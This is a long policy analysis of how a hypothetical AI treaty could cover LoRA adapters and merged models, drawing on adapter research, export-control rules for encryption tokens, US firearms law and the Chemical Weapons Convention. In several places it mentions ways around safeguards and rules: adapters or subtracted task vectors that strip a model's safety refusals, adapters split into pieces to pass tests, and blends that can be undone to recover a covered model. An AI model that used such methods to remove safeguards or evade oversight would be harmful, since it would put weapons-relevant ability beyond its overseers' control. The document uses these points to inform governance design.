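Early studies reached different conclusions about how much adapters lose compared with full fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues reported that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four models, including GPT-3. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues used larger training sets and found that LoRA learned less of the new task but preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of those earlier abilities, while one with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the two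 scored almost the same. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that adapters also tended to forget less when both methods had learned the new task equally well, which suggests that they don't forget less only because they learn less.

To find when an adapter matches full fine-tuning, Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models on two large sets of worked examples, with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in each case. High-rank adapters followed almost the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters did too, until they ran out of capacity and learned more slowly. Placement also mattered. An adapter with 0.25 billion parameters applied only to the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to one another, did worse than one with 0.24 billion applied to the feed-forward layers, which hold most of a model's parameters. File size is therefore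 an unreliable guide to what an adapter can do, even among adapters for the same base model.

Thinking Machines cites two figures that give a rough upper limit on an adapter's capacity. Neural networks can store about two bits per parameter, and a typical training text contains about one bit of new information per token, because a model can already predict much of it. At those rates, the 4 GB adapter for Corvus could memorise up to 7.8 billion tokens, or tens of thousands of books. The two-bit figure comes from artificial data and very long training, so a real adapter would probably hold less. It could still hold the literature of a technical specialty, but not the 50 trillion tokens that Corvus was trained on.

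Reinforcement learning needs far less adapter capacity. The model attempts each problem many times and learns from whether its final answers are correct, so each attempt provides roughly one bit of information. Thinking Machines trained a Llama model on about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, which yields at most 320,000 bits. A rank-1 adapter for that model has 3 million parameters, and it did as well as full fine-tuning.

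Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter much smaller still. Their method, TinyLoRA, modifies each matrix as follows:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the base model's weight matrix and describe its strongest directions, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training sets only the numbers v, which different layers can share. With 13 such numbers, which take up 26 bytes, a Qwen model of about 7.6 billion parameters scored 91 percent on GSM8K.

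The size of that improvement is less certain, because the paper's text gives a starting score of 76 percent but its results table lists 88.2 percent, a figure from other researchers' work. The average over six maths tests is more informative. It rose from 40.3 to 50.1 with 13 numbers and to 53.2 with 196, compared with 55.2 for full fine-tuning.

These results depended on the training method and the base model. When the model was trained to imitate worked solutions instead of by reinforcement learning, it reached only 83 percent on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen had seen similar problems in pre-training. All the tests were in mathematics. Larger models needed fewer numbers, and Morris and colleagues suggest that a trillion-parameter model might need only a handful for many tasks,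 though they did not test one.

### Bringing out an ability and adding one

An adapter can improve a model by bringing out an ability the base model almost had or by supplying one it lacked. The distinction matters for a treaty because it determines whether the capability is mostly in the base model or in the adapter file that crosses the border.

The 13-number result is good evidence of the first kind. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about enough to write out the alphabet once. A method for solving word problems does not fit in that space, so the model must have had nearly all of it before training. Morris and colleagues suggest that training mainly changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer answers.

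In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) reached a similar view from a different experiment. They replaced LoRA with a "shift", one list of numbers per layer that the software adds identically for every input, so any difference between the model's answers to two questions must come from the frozen base. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, the shift averaged 74.6 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for a rank-8 LoRA and 62.0 percent for the unmodified models. On a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the shift had 40,000 numbers and the LoRA had 9.2 million.

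They also trained adapters on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. On science and expert questions, the adapted checkpoints did no better than always giving the most common answer until the model had been pre-trained on 105 billion tokens. The same kind of adapter worked on later checkpoints, so the earlier ones had failed for lack of pre-training.

There were exceptions. At 9 billion tokens, LoRA could make the same model write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the shift managed 8 at most. LoRA evidently supplied something that the base model did not yet have ready. The shift could also store new information. When Gröger and colleagues taught models an arbitrary letter cipher and a made-up lookup table, neither of which could have been in the pre-training data, the shift did as well as LoRA. A tiny adapter can therefore add a small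 amount of knowledge, which weakens any inference from file size alone.

Other experiments were designed to add knowledge. In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) built a hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter in under a second. In one test they hid a random four-digit number in a long text, converted the text into an adapter and asked a small Gemma model for the number without showing it the text, so the correct answer could only come from the adapter. Accuracy was close to perfect for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, five times as much as the model can process at once. On ordinary reading-comprehension questions, the model with the adapter scored 82.5 percent as high as it did when given the passage itself.

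*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test on a version of DeepSeek V4 with 284 billion parameters. With an adapter made from an unseen document, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9 percent of the time, against 63.4 percent without it. Predicting each token is easier than reciting the document, because the test supplies the correct text up to that point. The adapter also depends on what the base model can already do, since the model got nearly two-thirds of the tokens right without it.

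A small adapter's size is thus fairly strong evidence that it brings out an ability the model already has, but being large is only weak evidence that an adapter adds a new one. On average, 40,000 numbers could do everything that Gröger and colleagues' 9.2-million-parameter LoRA did. Adapters successfully added facts, tables and simple rules, but none of the experiments shows one giving a weak model an expert skill far above its level. That might take training closer to pre-training, where adapters perform worse than full fine-tuning. The experiments also didn't measure dangerous capabilities, which may combine facts with skills in ways that maths and reading tests don't capture.

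This suggests that most of the general ability of the adapter and the public model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would come from the public model, and that the adapter might supply specialised knowledge. The distinction matters less for someone who already has Corvus, because an ability that nobody could use without the adapter is new in practice. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's safety training, which makes existing knowledge available without adding any.

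### Moving an adapter to a different base

An adapter normally works only with the model it was trained on. If another model's matrices have different dimensions, the addition W + BA is impossible. Even when the dimensions match, two models trained separately represent the same idea with different patterns of numbers, so the correction would change the second model arbitrarily.

Researchers have found ways to translate an update from one base model to another. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, run the same inputs through both models, calculate the rotation that best aligns their internal patterns, and apply it to the update. They tested this on image-recognition models of different widths. The unmodified target model averaged 58.8 percent on eight tests. Padding the update with zeros to make it fit did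 not help (58.5 percent). The rotated update gave 66.6 percent with two batches of example images, and fine-tuning the target directly gave 90.4 percent, so translation recovered about a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning.

*Cross-LoRA* (Xia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to move adapters between small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models by comparing only their weights, without training data. The moved adapters improved scores by 0.85 percent on average, compared with 0.98 percent for adapters trained directly on the target model. This is a weak test of transfer because even direct training produced very little gain. In a later comparison by Ramp Labs, Cross-LoRA recovered only about 14 percent of the gain on a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

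In the same comparison, a method designed for transfer from the start did better. *PorTAL* (Geist, 2026) stores what is learned about a task in a form that isn't tied to any base model, and a decoder turns it into an adapter for each one. Moving to a new base model requires retraining only a small part of the decoder. This recovered about 98 percent of an ordinary adapter's gain on an unseen model from the same family and 94 percent on one from a different family. Devine and colleagues use a similar design for documents, in which at most about a tenth of the hypernetwork is specific to one base model.

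A slower method is to train a new adapter on the target model instead of translating the old adapter's weights. Trans-LoRA, as *GRAFT* (2026) describes it, does this by using the original model and its adapter as a teacher, with artificial examples of the task. This requires access to the original base model, so someone who had only an adapter for Corvus could not do it. Cross-LoRA also requires the original base model's weights, and Rinaldi and colleagues' method requires running that model.

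Given these experiments, treaty drafters cannot safely assume that an adapter will always work with only one base. The experiments are much weaker evidence that an adapter could carry Corvus's abilities to a weak model. Geist's bases had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and both high recovery figures are relative to an adapter trained on the target itself, so the target could already learn the task.

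## Can an adapter alone be a covered object?

If most of an adapted model's ability comes from its base, a treaty could reasonably control bases and ignore adapters. This works fairly well while the base is closely held, as Corvus is, but badly for a base that anyone can download.

### Why a treaty might leave adapters out

An adapter does nothing without its base model, so a treaty that keeps Corvus from spreading also makes Corvus adapters useless to most people who might obtain them.

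Replacing an adapter also takes little compute. At a realistic rate of 4×10^14 useful operations per second for each H100 chip, 16 chips with enough memory could carry out the 4×10^21 operations for a billion-token Corvus adapter in about a week. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues leaves clusters of that size unregulated. A party that had the base model and the training data but couldn't get the adapter from abroad could therefore train its own where inspectors wouldn't see it.

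A duty to declare every adapter would also create a lot of work. The Qwen family alone has more than 150,000 public derivatives, so there would be many adapters to declare even if they were a small share of the total. Some hypernetworks make a new adapter for each input, so the duty could apply to files that exist for only a moment.

Nearly all of these files are probably harmless. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted lightly retrained public models from its 2025 export rule, recognising that people may need to fine-tune them for beneficial uses. It also noted in the same document that small organisations had used public models to build many of the leading translation applications.

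### Why a treaty might include them

Some of the Bureau's reasoning, however, supports covering an adapter alone. The Bureau left models trained with less than 10^26 operations uncontrolled because their weights were already stored around the world, which would have made controls ineffective. If a treaty can no longer stop a base model from spreading, the adapter may be the only part of the combination it can still control. Theft could have the same result. The Bureau warned that even one diversion would make it difficult to stop a model's weights from spreading further.

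Adapters also matter between states that lawfully hold the base model. Suppose two states each have a declared copy of Corvus, and one trains an adapter that removes the model's refusals to help with weapons. That state could send the adapter to the other without moving a complete model across a border. The recipient could have removed the refusals itself, but receiving the adapter saves it that work.

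Adapters take little compute to train, but the training data may be much harder to get. If a weapons laboratory trained an adapter on years of unpublished results, the training might take a day, but nobody outside the laboratory could repeat it. By contrast, anyone with the base model could recreate an adapter that only brings out an ability the model already has, and banning that file might delay them by a week. The value of covering an adapter therefore depends mostly on whether the recipient could recreate it, which can't be judged from its size or training compute.

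### How the answer depends on the base

The table compares three kinds of base. The "line" is a level of dangerous ability, such as being able to help substantially with making a biological weapon, at which the parties would want to cover a complete model. Corvus is assumed to be above the line already.

| Base | The model stays below the line with the adapter | The model is above the line with the adapter |
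|---|---|---|
| Covered and closely held, like Corvus | Not a useful category: if an adapter weakens Corvus, the user can switch it off | Corvus was above the line already, so controlling Corvus does most of the work; the adapter matters to those who hold Corvus |
| Uncovered and closely held | Nothing to control | The treaty can control the base, the adapter or both |
| Public | Nothing to control | Only the adapter is left to control |

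The case for covering an adapter is strongest when adding it to a public model would put that model above the treaty's threshold. The experiments on adapter capacity do not establish how often that happens. A rule for adapters to public models would also have to separate a few dangerous ones from a very large number of harmless ones for the same model.

### Why a compute threshold gives the wrong answers

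A treaty could count an adapter's compute in two ways. One is to count only the adapter's own training. The Corvus adapter took 4×10^21 operations to train, 1/25,000 of the imagined treaty's threshold of 10^26. To pass the threshold, its developer would have to train it on about 25 trillion tokens, half as many as went into Corvus, so in practice this method would never cover an adapter.

The other way is to add the base's compute:

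C_total = C_base + C_adapter

For Corvus and its adapter, the total is 3.00004×10^26 operations. For the public model, which was trained with 5×10^25 operations, adding an adapter that took the same amount of training as Corvus's brings the total to 5.0004×10^25. The adapter barely changes either total, so whether it is covered depends on the base model. A treaty that used this method would cover an adapter that makes Corvus write limericks but not one that enables the public model to design toxins.

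A separate, lower compute threshold for adapters wouldn't help much, because the compute used to train an adapter is a poor guide to its effect. A translation company might train an adapter on far more text than someone would use to remove a model's refusals.

The American export entry 4E091 has the same difficulty and can be interpreted in two ways. Under the reading that favours coverage, every adapter for Corvus would need a licence, including the one for limericks, while under the exporter's reading none would. The adapter for the public model would normally need no licence under either reading.

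The Bureau's rule on machine-generated data could change that last answer. The rule applies when training on such data reaches ten percent of the operations. Suppose Corvus wrote all the training text for the public model's adapter. Training on that text is less than 0.01 percent of the total for base and adapter, so the rule does not apply and the file stays far below the threshold. If only the adapter's operations count, the share is 100 percent, and the developer must add the 3×10^26 operations used to train Corvus, which puts the same file at three times the threshold.

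The entry's exemption for published models also makes adapters harder to control. If Corvus's developer published its weights, the exemption would by implication cover the adapter too, even though the adapter would then be the only part a government could still hope to contain.

### Encryption keys as controlled items

Some existing laws cover a converting part by itself. The closest software example is in export controls on encryption. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of governments that agree on a common list of arms and dual-use goods, and each government applies the list through its own laws. Entry 5.A.2.b of the group's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) covers a "cryptographic activation token".

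The American version, entry 5A002.b, has almost the same wording. The United States revises its control list to match what the Wassenaar governments agree, as it did in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation, Removal of Foreign National Review* (2016). The governments agreed on a newer edition of the common list in 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's control list, amended the same year, still has separate entries for tokens.

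Suppose a manufacturer sells a network switch with strong built-in encryption that the customer needs a licence key to unlock. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Cryptographic Activation* explains that the main encryption entry does not cover the switch until someone activates the encryption. Until then, the token entry covers the key. The manufacturer can therefore export the locked switch without an export licence under the main entry, but must treat the key as a controlled item.

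The definition of a token has two branches, which correspond to the two adapter cases. A token is an item "designed or modified" to do one of two things:

- turn a product outside the encryption controls into one inside them, as an adapter might lift the public model above the line; or
- enable more controlled functions in a product that is already inside, as an adapter might give Corvus a new dangerous ability.

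The key's status in both branches depends on what the complete product can do once the key is applied. A key that produces only an exempt mass-market product is not a token under the first branch. A treaty could likewise judge adapters by what they enable, which a compute total cannot measure.

Entry 5.D.2.b of the Wassenaar Arrangement list extends the control to software with the characteristics of a token. This precedent helps answer the objection that an adapter is only a file of numbers. In its notes to the American version, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it controls encryption software for its "functional capacity" and not for its value as information.

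The comparison with encryption controls has limits. Those controls can use a simple threshold, such as a symmetric key longer than 56 bits, which an official can check in a product's specification. Officials have no similar number for judging whether an adapted model can help design a pathogen.

A licence key also differs from an adapter in who can make it and what it works on. Under the American definition, the manufacturer builds in the activation mechanism and ties it to one unit or one customer. But anyone with a model's weights can train an adapter without the developer's help, and the adapter will work on every copy of that model.

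Under the encryption rules, if someone can turn on a product's encryption by any means other than a secure activation, the main entry covers the product as if the encryption were already on. By the same reasoning, a treaty should cover a model itself if outsiders can bring out a dangerous ability with a cheap adapter. Developers would then need to test a model with the kinds of adapters outsiders could make before publishing it. This requirement would not address models that are already public.

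The Wassenaar list exempts some mass-market products. It also exempts a component for one of these products, but only if, among other conditions, security is not the component's main function and it neither changes nor adds encryption functions. A treaty could likewise exempt an adapter that neither adds a listed dangerous ability nor removes a safeguard. An adapter for a regional dialect should qualify, although someone might need to check that its training hadn't accidentally weakened the model's refusals.

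### Parts that count as machineguns

American firearms law goes further and gives some conversion parts the same legal status as the finished weapon. Section 5845(b) of the *Internal Revenue Code* defines a machinegun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically with a single function of the trigger. The definition also includes any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machinegun, even if the part's owner has no weapon that it fits.

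Until 1986, the definition of a machinegun covered combinations of conversion parts but not single parts. Under that wording, a ruling reprinted in *Appendix B* classified the drop-in auto sear, which makes a semi-automatic rifle fire automatically, as a combination of parts and therefore as a machinegun. Congress added single parts in 1986 and required them to be "solely and exclusively" for conversion, but it did not add those words to the rule for combinations.

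The test is looser still for parts that convert something into a "destructive device", such as a bomb or grenade. A combination of parts counts if it was "either designed or intended" for that use and can readily be assembled into a destructive device. Congress evidently chose different tests of purpose for different dangers, and treaty drafters could do the same.

The comparison with adapters holds best when the base model is public. Semi-automatic rifles are legal and common in the United States, so controlling the conversion part is more practical than controlling every rifle it might fit. The law also covers the part before anyone installs it, and a treaty would need to do the same for an adapter sent to someone who already has the base model.

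Almost no adapter would meet a test that requires it to be "solely and exclusively" for weapons, because many adapters have mixed uses. An adapter trained on virology papers might help one user design a vaccine and another make a virus more transmissible, so its developer could truthfully deny that it was solely for weapons. Even someone who deliberately trained a weapons adapter could add some cooking recipes to the data and point to the second use.

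A treaty could drop "solely" and require only that someone designed the adapter to convert a model, but that would still require evidence of design. With guns, the evidence can be physical. In *United States v. Thomas Kuzma* (2020), Collins wrote for a federal appeals court that whether a weapon is "designed to shoot" automatically depends on its objective structural features. The case concerned whole weapons, but an examiner could also inspect the shape of a sear. An adapter's matrices have the same structure whether its developer trained it on a dialect or on toxicology, so evidence of its purpose would have to come from the training data, the developer's records or tests of what the adapter does.

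The auto sear ruling exempted sears made before 1 November 1981 from the National Firearms Act classification. An exemption for adapters made before a treaty took effect would be much easier to abuse, because a new copy of an old adapter is identical to the original and anyone can change the date stored with a file.

### Four possible rules

The simplest rule is never to cover an adapter alone. The best reason to reject this rule is that it leaves no control when the base model is public. Supporters can reply that banning adapter files would achieve little in that case, because the base already has most of the ability and another adapter might take only days to make. That reply does not hold for an adapter trained on secret data.

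A treaty could instead cover an adapter together with its base. A state that held Corvus would have to declare its adapters for Corvus, and could not send one to another holder without permission. A sender might claim not to know whether the recipient had Corvus, but the parties could check their declarations of covered models, which would settle the question unless the recipient had hidden its copy. The rule would also cover the limerick adapter. To limit the paperwork, a state could list all its adapters for one base in a single declaration.

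This rule does not work for public base models. Since everyone can obtain the base model, the treaty would have to cover every adapter for it or none. Drafters could limit the rule to covered base models and leave adapters for other base models uncovered, but this is tolerable only if adapters rarely raise public models above the treaty's threshold.

The third possibility is to cover an adapter if someone designed it to lift its base model above the line. The main difficulty is that adapters can have mixed uses, so a developer can nearly always name a harmless purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security already presumes that components providing the functions needed for information security are "specially designed" for it. A treaty could similarly presume that adapters trained on listed kinds of data, such as methods for making viruses more transmissible, were designed to lift their base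 models above the line, and let the developer present evidence to the contrary. A design test would still miss an adapter that turned out to be dangerous by accident, so the treaty could also cover adapters that a developer knows to be dangerous.

The last option is to cover an adapter according to its tested effect, whatever its developer intended. This handles mixed uses best, because an adapter that helps with both vaccines and weapons would be covered if it helped enough with weapons. Inspectors would not need to test every adapter, which answers the usual objection that there are far too many to run each one on its base. For a public base, they could download the model and test only adapters that met some condition, such as training on listed data or transfer by a government laboratory. For Corvus, they could run the tests at the holder's site.

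Testing has two other weaknesses that are harder to fix. A poor test can miss an ability that a skilled user would find, and a developer has a reason to prefer poor tests. A sender could also easily divide an adapter into pieces that pass, for example by sending a rank-16 adapter as sixteen rank-1 adapters that the recipient adds together. Testing all of a sender's adapters for the same base model together would catch this if inspectors knew about every file.

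The tests of design and effect would work better together. The training data and the developer's records could show which few adapters are worth testing, and whether the treaty covers those adapters could depend on the test results. This may be unnecessary for adapters for closely held models such as Corvus, because the treaty could cover them along with their base model without measuring what each one does.

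## When models are merged or share components, what should the treaty count?

An adapter has one base model, so a treaty can define the adapter's status by reference to that model. A merged model has two or more parents, which may differ in status, and a shared component belongs to several models. Drafters have to decide what a merged model inherits from its parents and how many times to count a component that several models use.

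### Arithmetic on four weights

Merging requires no additional training (Song and Zheng, 2026, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*), and the simplest methods are ordinary arithmetic. For example, a base model might have four weights, all equal to 10. One developer fine-tunes it on mathematics and gets (14, 10, 16, 11). Another fine-tunes it on code and gets (10, 18, 8, 9).

Plain averaging uses the formula

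W_merged = λW₁ + (1 − λ)W₂

where λ is the share given to the first model. With equal shares, the result is (12, 14, 12, 10). The maths developer had raised the first weight by 4, and the merged model keeps only half of that change.

Task arithmetic avoids this dilution by adding the deltas, called task vectors, to the base. Here the task vectors are (4, 0, 6, 1) for mathematics and (0, 8, −2, −1) for code. Adding both gives (14, 18, 14, 10), so the changes to the first two numbers survive in full. A developer can also subtract a task vector to make a model worse at something. Someone with copies of a model from before and after its safety training could presumably weaken that training in the same way.

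The third weight is still a compromise, because one developer raised it and the other lowered it. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) describes a method called TIES, which handles such conflicts in three steps. It first keeps only the largest changes in each task vector. Keeping the largest two of the four changes in each leaves (4, 0, 6, 0) and (0, 8, −2, 0). It then picks a direction for each weight. For the third weight, +6 outweighs −2, so TIES picks the positive direction and drops the −2. Finally, it averages the remaining changes for each weight, which gives (4, 8, 6, 0) and a merged model of (14, 18, 16, 10).

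DARE, another method, sets a random fraction p of the numbers in each task vector to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. With p at one half, (4, 0, 6, 1) might become (8, 0, 0, 2). This is a crude approximation with four numbers, but in a model with billions of weights the errors tend to cancel out. Task vectors with more zeros also conflict less often when a developer adds them together.

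### Stacks and experts

Some merging methods leave the parent models' weights unchanged. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes stacking whole layers from different models, so that text might pass through the first 20 layers of one model and then the last 15 of another. Hobbyists call this "frankenmerging". Good combinations are hard to find because 64 layers and a path of 60 steps allow about 10^109 possible paths. Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm to search a much smaller set. They kept the layers in their original order, repeated that sequence a few times, and had the algorithm choose only which layers to include.

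Another method turns each parent into an expert in a mixture-of-experts model. The builder places the parents' feed-forward layers side by side, shares or averages the other parts, and adds a router, a small component that decides which experts process each token.

In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), most of them at the non-profit research institute Ai2, designed such a model for organisations that cannot share their data. They first trained a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The owner of each private dataset would then freeze a copy of that model and train one new expert beside it on 50 billion tokens. Because every expert is trained to work with the same frozen model, the experts also work with one another without being trained together. The full version has eight experts, including the public one, and 37 billion parameters.

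### When merging works

Models can be averaged only if their architectures match, because each weight in one model needs a counterpart in the other. Even then, averaging separately trained models can fail because they store the same ideas differently. If one model's first unit responds to questions and its second to dates, and the order is reversed in the other model, averaging produces two units that respond weakly to both.

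Researchers have methods for lining up the units of separately trained models, but most merging avoids the need for them by using parent models with a common ancestor. Akiba and colleagues describe weight merging as confined to fine-tuned descendants of one base model, but stacking does not have this restriction.

Merging can fail even when the models share an ancestor, because they may have moved too far from it. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, started with a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 31.3 across seven kinds of test. They trained separate copies for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, then averaged the copies' weights. The merged model scored 36.9 when the copies had received only the usual final stages of training. It scored 6.5 when they had also gone through mid-training, a longer stage on large specialised datasets,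 and its maths score was 0.3, compared with 23.6 for the original model.

When the same team joined its specialists as experts instead of averaging them, the combined model scored 49.1. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the method and on how far the parent models had diverged. *From Parameters to Behaviors* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 150 papers, concludes that current theory cannot predict when a combination will succeed, so an official cannot determine what a merged model can do just from knowing its parents.

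### What merging has achieved so far

Wortsman and colleagues showed in 2022 that averaging several fine-tuned versions of one image model could improve the model, and called the results "model soups". Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic soon after. According to Akiba and colleagues, merged models dominated a well-known public ranking of open language models by 2024.

Akiba and colleagues combined models that were good at Japanese with models that were good at mathematics, using an evolutionary algorithm to choose the mixing proportions for each layer. The merged model could solve maths problems in Japanese and, with 7 billion parameters, beat some earlier Japanese models with 70 billion on standard tests. This result should worry treaty drafters most, because the model gained a combination of skills without any further training of its weights. A journal version of the paper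 appeared in 2025.

Merging arbitrarily chosen models improves performance much less. Hitit and colleagues took four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, collected 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, and merged random selections of 2 to 12. Over 16 tests, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, generally by less than 1 percent. TIES, which involves more steps, performed about the same as the base model. The study measured general improvement, so it doesn't show that merging two models chosen for their complementary skills would work as poorly.

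Developers get better results when they control how the parent models are trained. Cohere, a Canadian company, made its 111-billion-parameter model through two rounds of merging, according to its paper *Command A* (2025). It trained one model to follow instructions, then made six specialists from it, for areas such as code, mathematics and safety. It averaged these into one model, used reinforcement learning to make six more specialists from that, averaged again, and finished with a polishing stage. The instruction-following model, 12 specialists, two averages and polished model add up to 16 sets of weights for one product.

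Cohere chose the mixing proportions by hand and found no significant benefit from more complicated methods. It put more effort into keeping the specialist models compatible, by starting them all from the same model and training each on some data from the other areas. Merging was fast and took little computing power. Testing the merged candidates took much longer, because the company tracked about 500 measures of performance.

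Merging may become less important to the largest developers. Cai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 2 combine or recover abilities through a form of distillation in which a teacher model corrects the new model's own attempts.

### Four rules of inheritance

The simplest rule would cover a merged model if any of its parents is a covered model. An official would need only a list of parents to apply it, and nobody could avoid it by merging Corvus with a harmless model. But a model with one part Corvus in a thousand would be covered, as would everything merged from it later. The rule also misses the third hard case, the merge of two models trained with 6×10^25 operations each, because neither parent is covered.

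A treaty could instead give the merged model the compute of its largest parent. If compute is the only test, this rule always gives the same result as the first one, because if any parent is above the threshold, the largest is too. The results can differ if the treaty also covers some models because of their tested abilities. They also differ if "largest" means the parent that supplied most of the weights, but a sender could easily evade that version by mixing 49 percent Corvus with 51 percent of an earlier checkpoint.

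Under a minimum-share rule, a covered parent would count only if it contributed more than some percentage of the merged model. This would exempt models with only a very small contribution from Corvus, if someone can measure that contribution.

The last of the four rules adds up the compute of all the parents. It is the only one that can cover the third hard case, with a total of 1.2×10^26 operations. But that total assumes that the parents have no training in common, and parents that can be usefully averaged probably share a base. If the base took 5.5×10^25 operations and each of the two parents added 5×10^24, each parent's total is 6×10^25, as in the hard case, but all the training behind the merged model comes to only 6.5×10^25.

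Merging two uncovered models is a smaller loophole than it appears, because simple averaging normally won't combine separate training runs totalling more than 10^26 operations into one working model. Someone would normally have to stack the models' layers or align the models before averaging their weights, and both are harder than averaging alone.

Adding up the parents' training compute can also cover too many models, because each parent's compute counts in full even if that parent contributed nothing useful. A stack of two large models that produces only nonsense would be covered. This error does little harm, since hardly anyone would want to keep or send such a model.

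### Does a common base count once or twice?

The European Commission has chosen to add compute. Under paragraph 121 of its guidelines, a developer who merges or averages weights must include the compute that went into training those weights. The same applies to a developer who starts a training run from existing weights. (For distillation, by contrast, the compute used to train the teacher model stays out of the total.)

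The instruction leaves a problem when the parents have a common base. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same base, which took 9×10^25 operations, and each adds 2×10^24. Each fine-tuned model has a total of 9.2×10^25. A third company averages them. If it adds the two totals, it gets

9.2×10^25 + 9.2×10^25 = 1.84×10^26

and if it counts the base only once, it gets

9×10^25 + 2×10^24 + 2×10^24 = 9.4×10^25.

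Our imagined treaty, with its threshold of 10^26, would cover the merged model under the first method but not the second. The model exceeds the EU's threshold of 10^25 under both methods, but the two methods would give different results there too if every compute figure were ten times smaller.

The Commission's guidelines do not settle whether to count a shared base once or once for each parent. Counting it once is the more natural reading, because the Commission's general principle is to include all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the base was trained only once. However, paragraph 121 has no instruction about overlaps, so a company that added its parents' published totals could say it had followed the wording. The Commission accepts estimates within 30 percent of the reported figure, but that allowance is too small to cover the difference here, since one answer is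 almost twice the other.

Counting the same training more than once would greatly overstate the computation used by a developer that merges repeatedly. If the first model took 3×10^24 operations in a process like Cohere's, with two rounds of six specialists, the first merged model's total would include that amount six times. Each of the six second-round specialists would start with that total, so the second merged model's total would include the original training 36 times. That comes to 1.08×10^26 operations, over the treaty's threshold, for a model that really took little more than 3×10^24.

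A treaty should therefore add up distinct training runs instead of parents' totals:

C_merged = the sum of the compute of every training run in the model's lineage, each counted once

This wording has a precedent in the American export rule on machine-generated data, under which nobody had to count an operation twice. Applying it requires records of the model's whole lineage, which a company that merges two downloaded models may not have.

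Even a correctly counted total can be a poor measure of ability. Averaging six fine-tuned versions of the 9×10^25 base would bring the total to 1.02×10^26, making the merged model a covered model. If the six were ordinary public versions, the experiments by Hitit and colleagues suggest that the merged model would be about as capable as the base.

The guidelines leave two smaller gaps. The one-third test for outside modifiers assumes a single original model, but a merge has more than one. It is also unclear whether compute spent searching for a good merge counts. Evolutionary merging runs many candidate models on test questions. The Commission excludes compute spent on purely diagnostic testing, but these tests determine the final weights. It also counts compute spent generating synthetic data that a developer later discards, so compute spent on rejected merges should probably count too.

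### Minimum shares in trade and chemistry

Two older bodies of law use minimum shares. One is US export law, where under the de minimis rule a foreign-made product with American parts generally comes under US control only if controlled American content exceeds 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for products going to a few heavily sanctioned countries. A French machine that sells for $100,000 and contains $20,000 of controlled American parts can go to most countries without US permission, but not to Iran. For some especially sensitive items, any amount brings the product under control.

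The rule is designed to limit how far American law reaches into other countries' trade, not to measure danger. It also relies on prices, which are easy to find for a machine part but almost impossible to establish for one parent model's contribution to a merged model, partly because many parents are free to download. Know-how presents a milder version of this problem under US law. A company that mixes American and foreign technology must send the government a one-time report explaining its calculation before it relies on the rule.

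The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules and uses concentration limits to determine which mixtures states must declare. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, and states generally need not declare a mixture containing 30 percent or less of one. For the toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, the limit is 1 percent, or 10 percent if the yearly amount is small enough. The treaty text has no such allowance for Schedule 1, which includes nerve agents. An AI treaty could similarly limit how much of an undeclared merged model may come from a given parent model, with a stricter limit for more dangerous parents.

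The Convention's text gives two reasons for declaring even a weak mixture: that someone could easily recover the chemical from it, and that the total amount is large. The first reason applies to weights, which can be easy to recover from a blend. Suppose the developer of Corvus has published a checkpoint from the first third of the model's training, and someone sends abroad a blend of 90 percent checkpoint and 10 percent Corvus. With the earlier numbers, the checkpoint is (10, 10, 10, 10), Corvus is (14, 10, 16, 11), and the blend is (10.4, 10, 10.6, 10.1). The recipient can recover Corvus by subtracting nine tenths of the public checkpoint from the blend and multiplying the remainder by ten.

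The recipient can recover the original model exactly, with a trivial amount of compute, if the sender stores the blend precisely enough. That precision would make the file larger than the original. Blending a model with public weights does little to make it safer or harder to use, unlike diluting a chemical a thousandfold, which usually does both, because the recipient can get the same public weights and remove them. Any minimum share would need an exception for blends that the recipient can undo.

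### Why a share of weights is not a share of capability

A minimum-share rule would also fail when nobody is trying to evade it, because a small part of a model can supply most of one ability. In FlexOlmo's full version, the maths expert makes up about 12 percent of the parameters, and its private training accounts for less than 4 percent of the tokens. The public model scored 8.2 on maths tests, and none of the other experts scored above 13.6 alone. The combined model scored 48.5, so nearly all of its maths ability came from an expert that a 25 percent rule would ignore.

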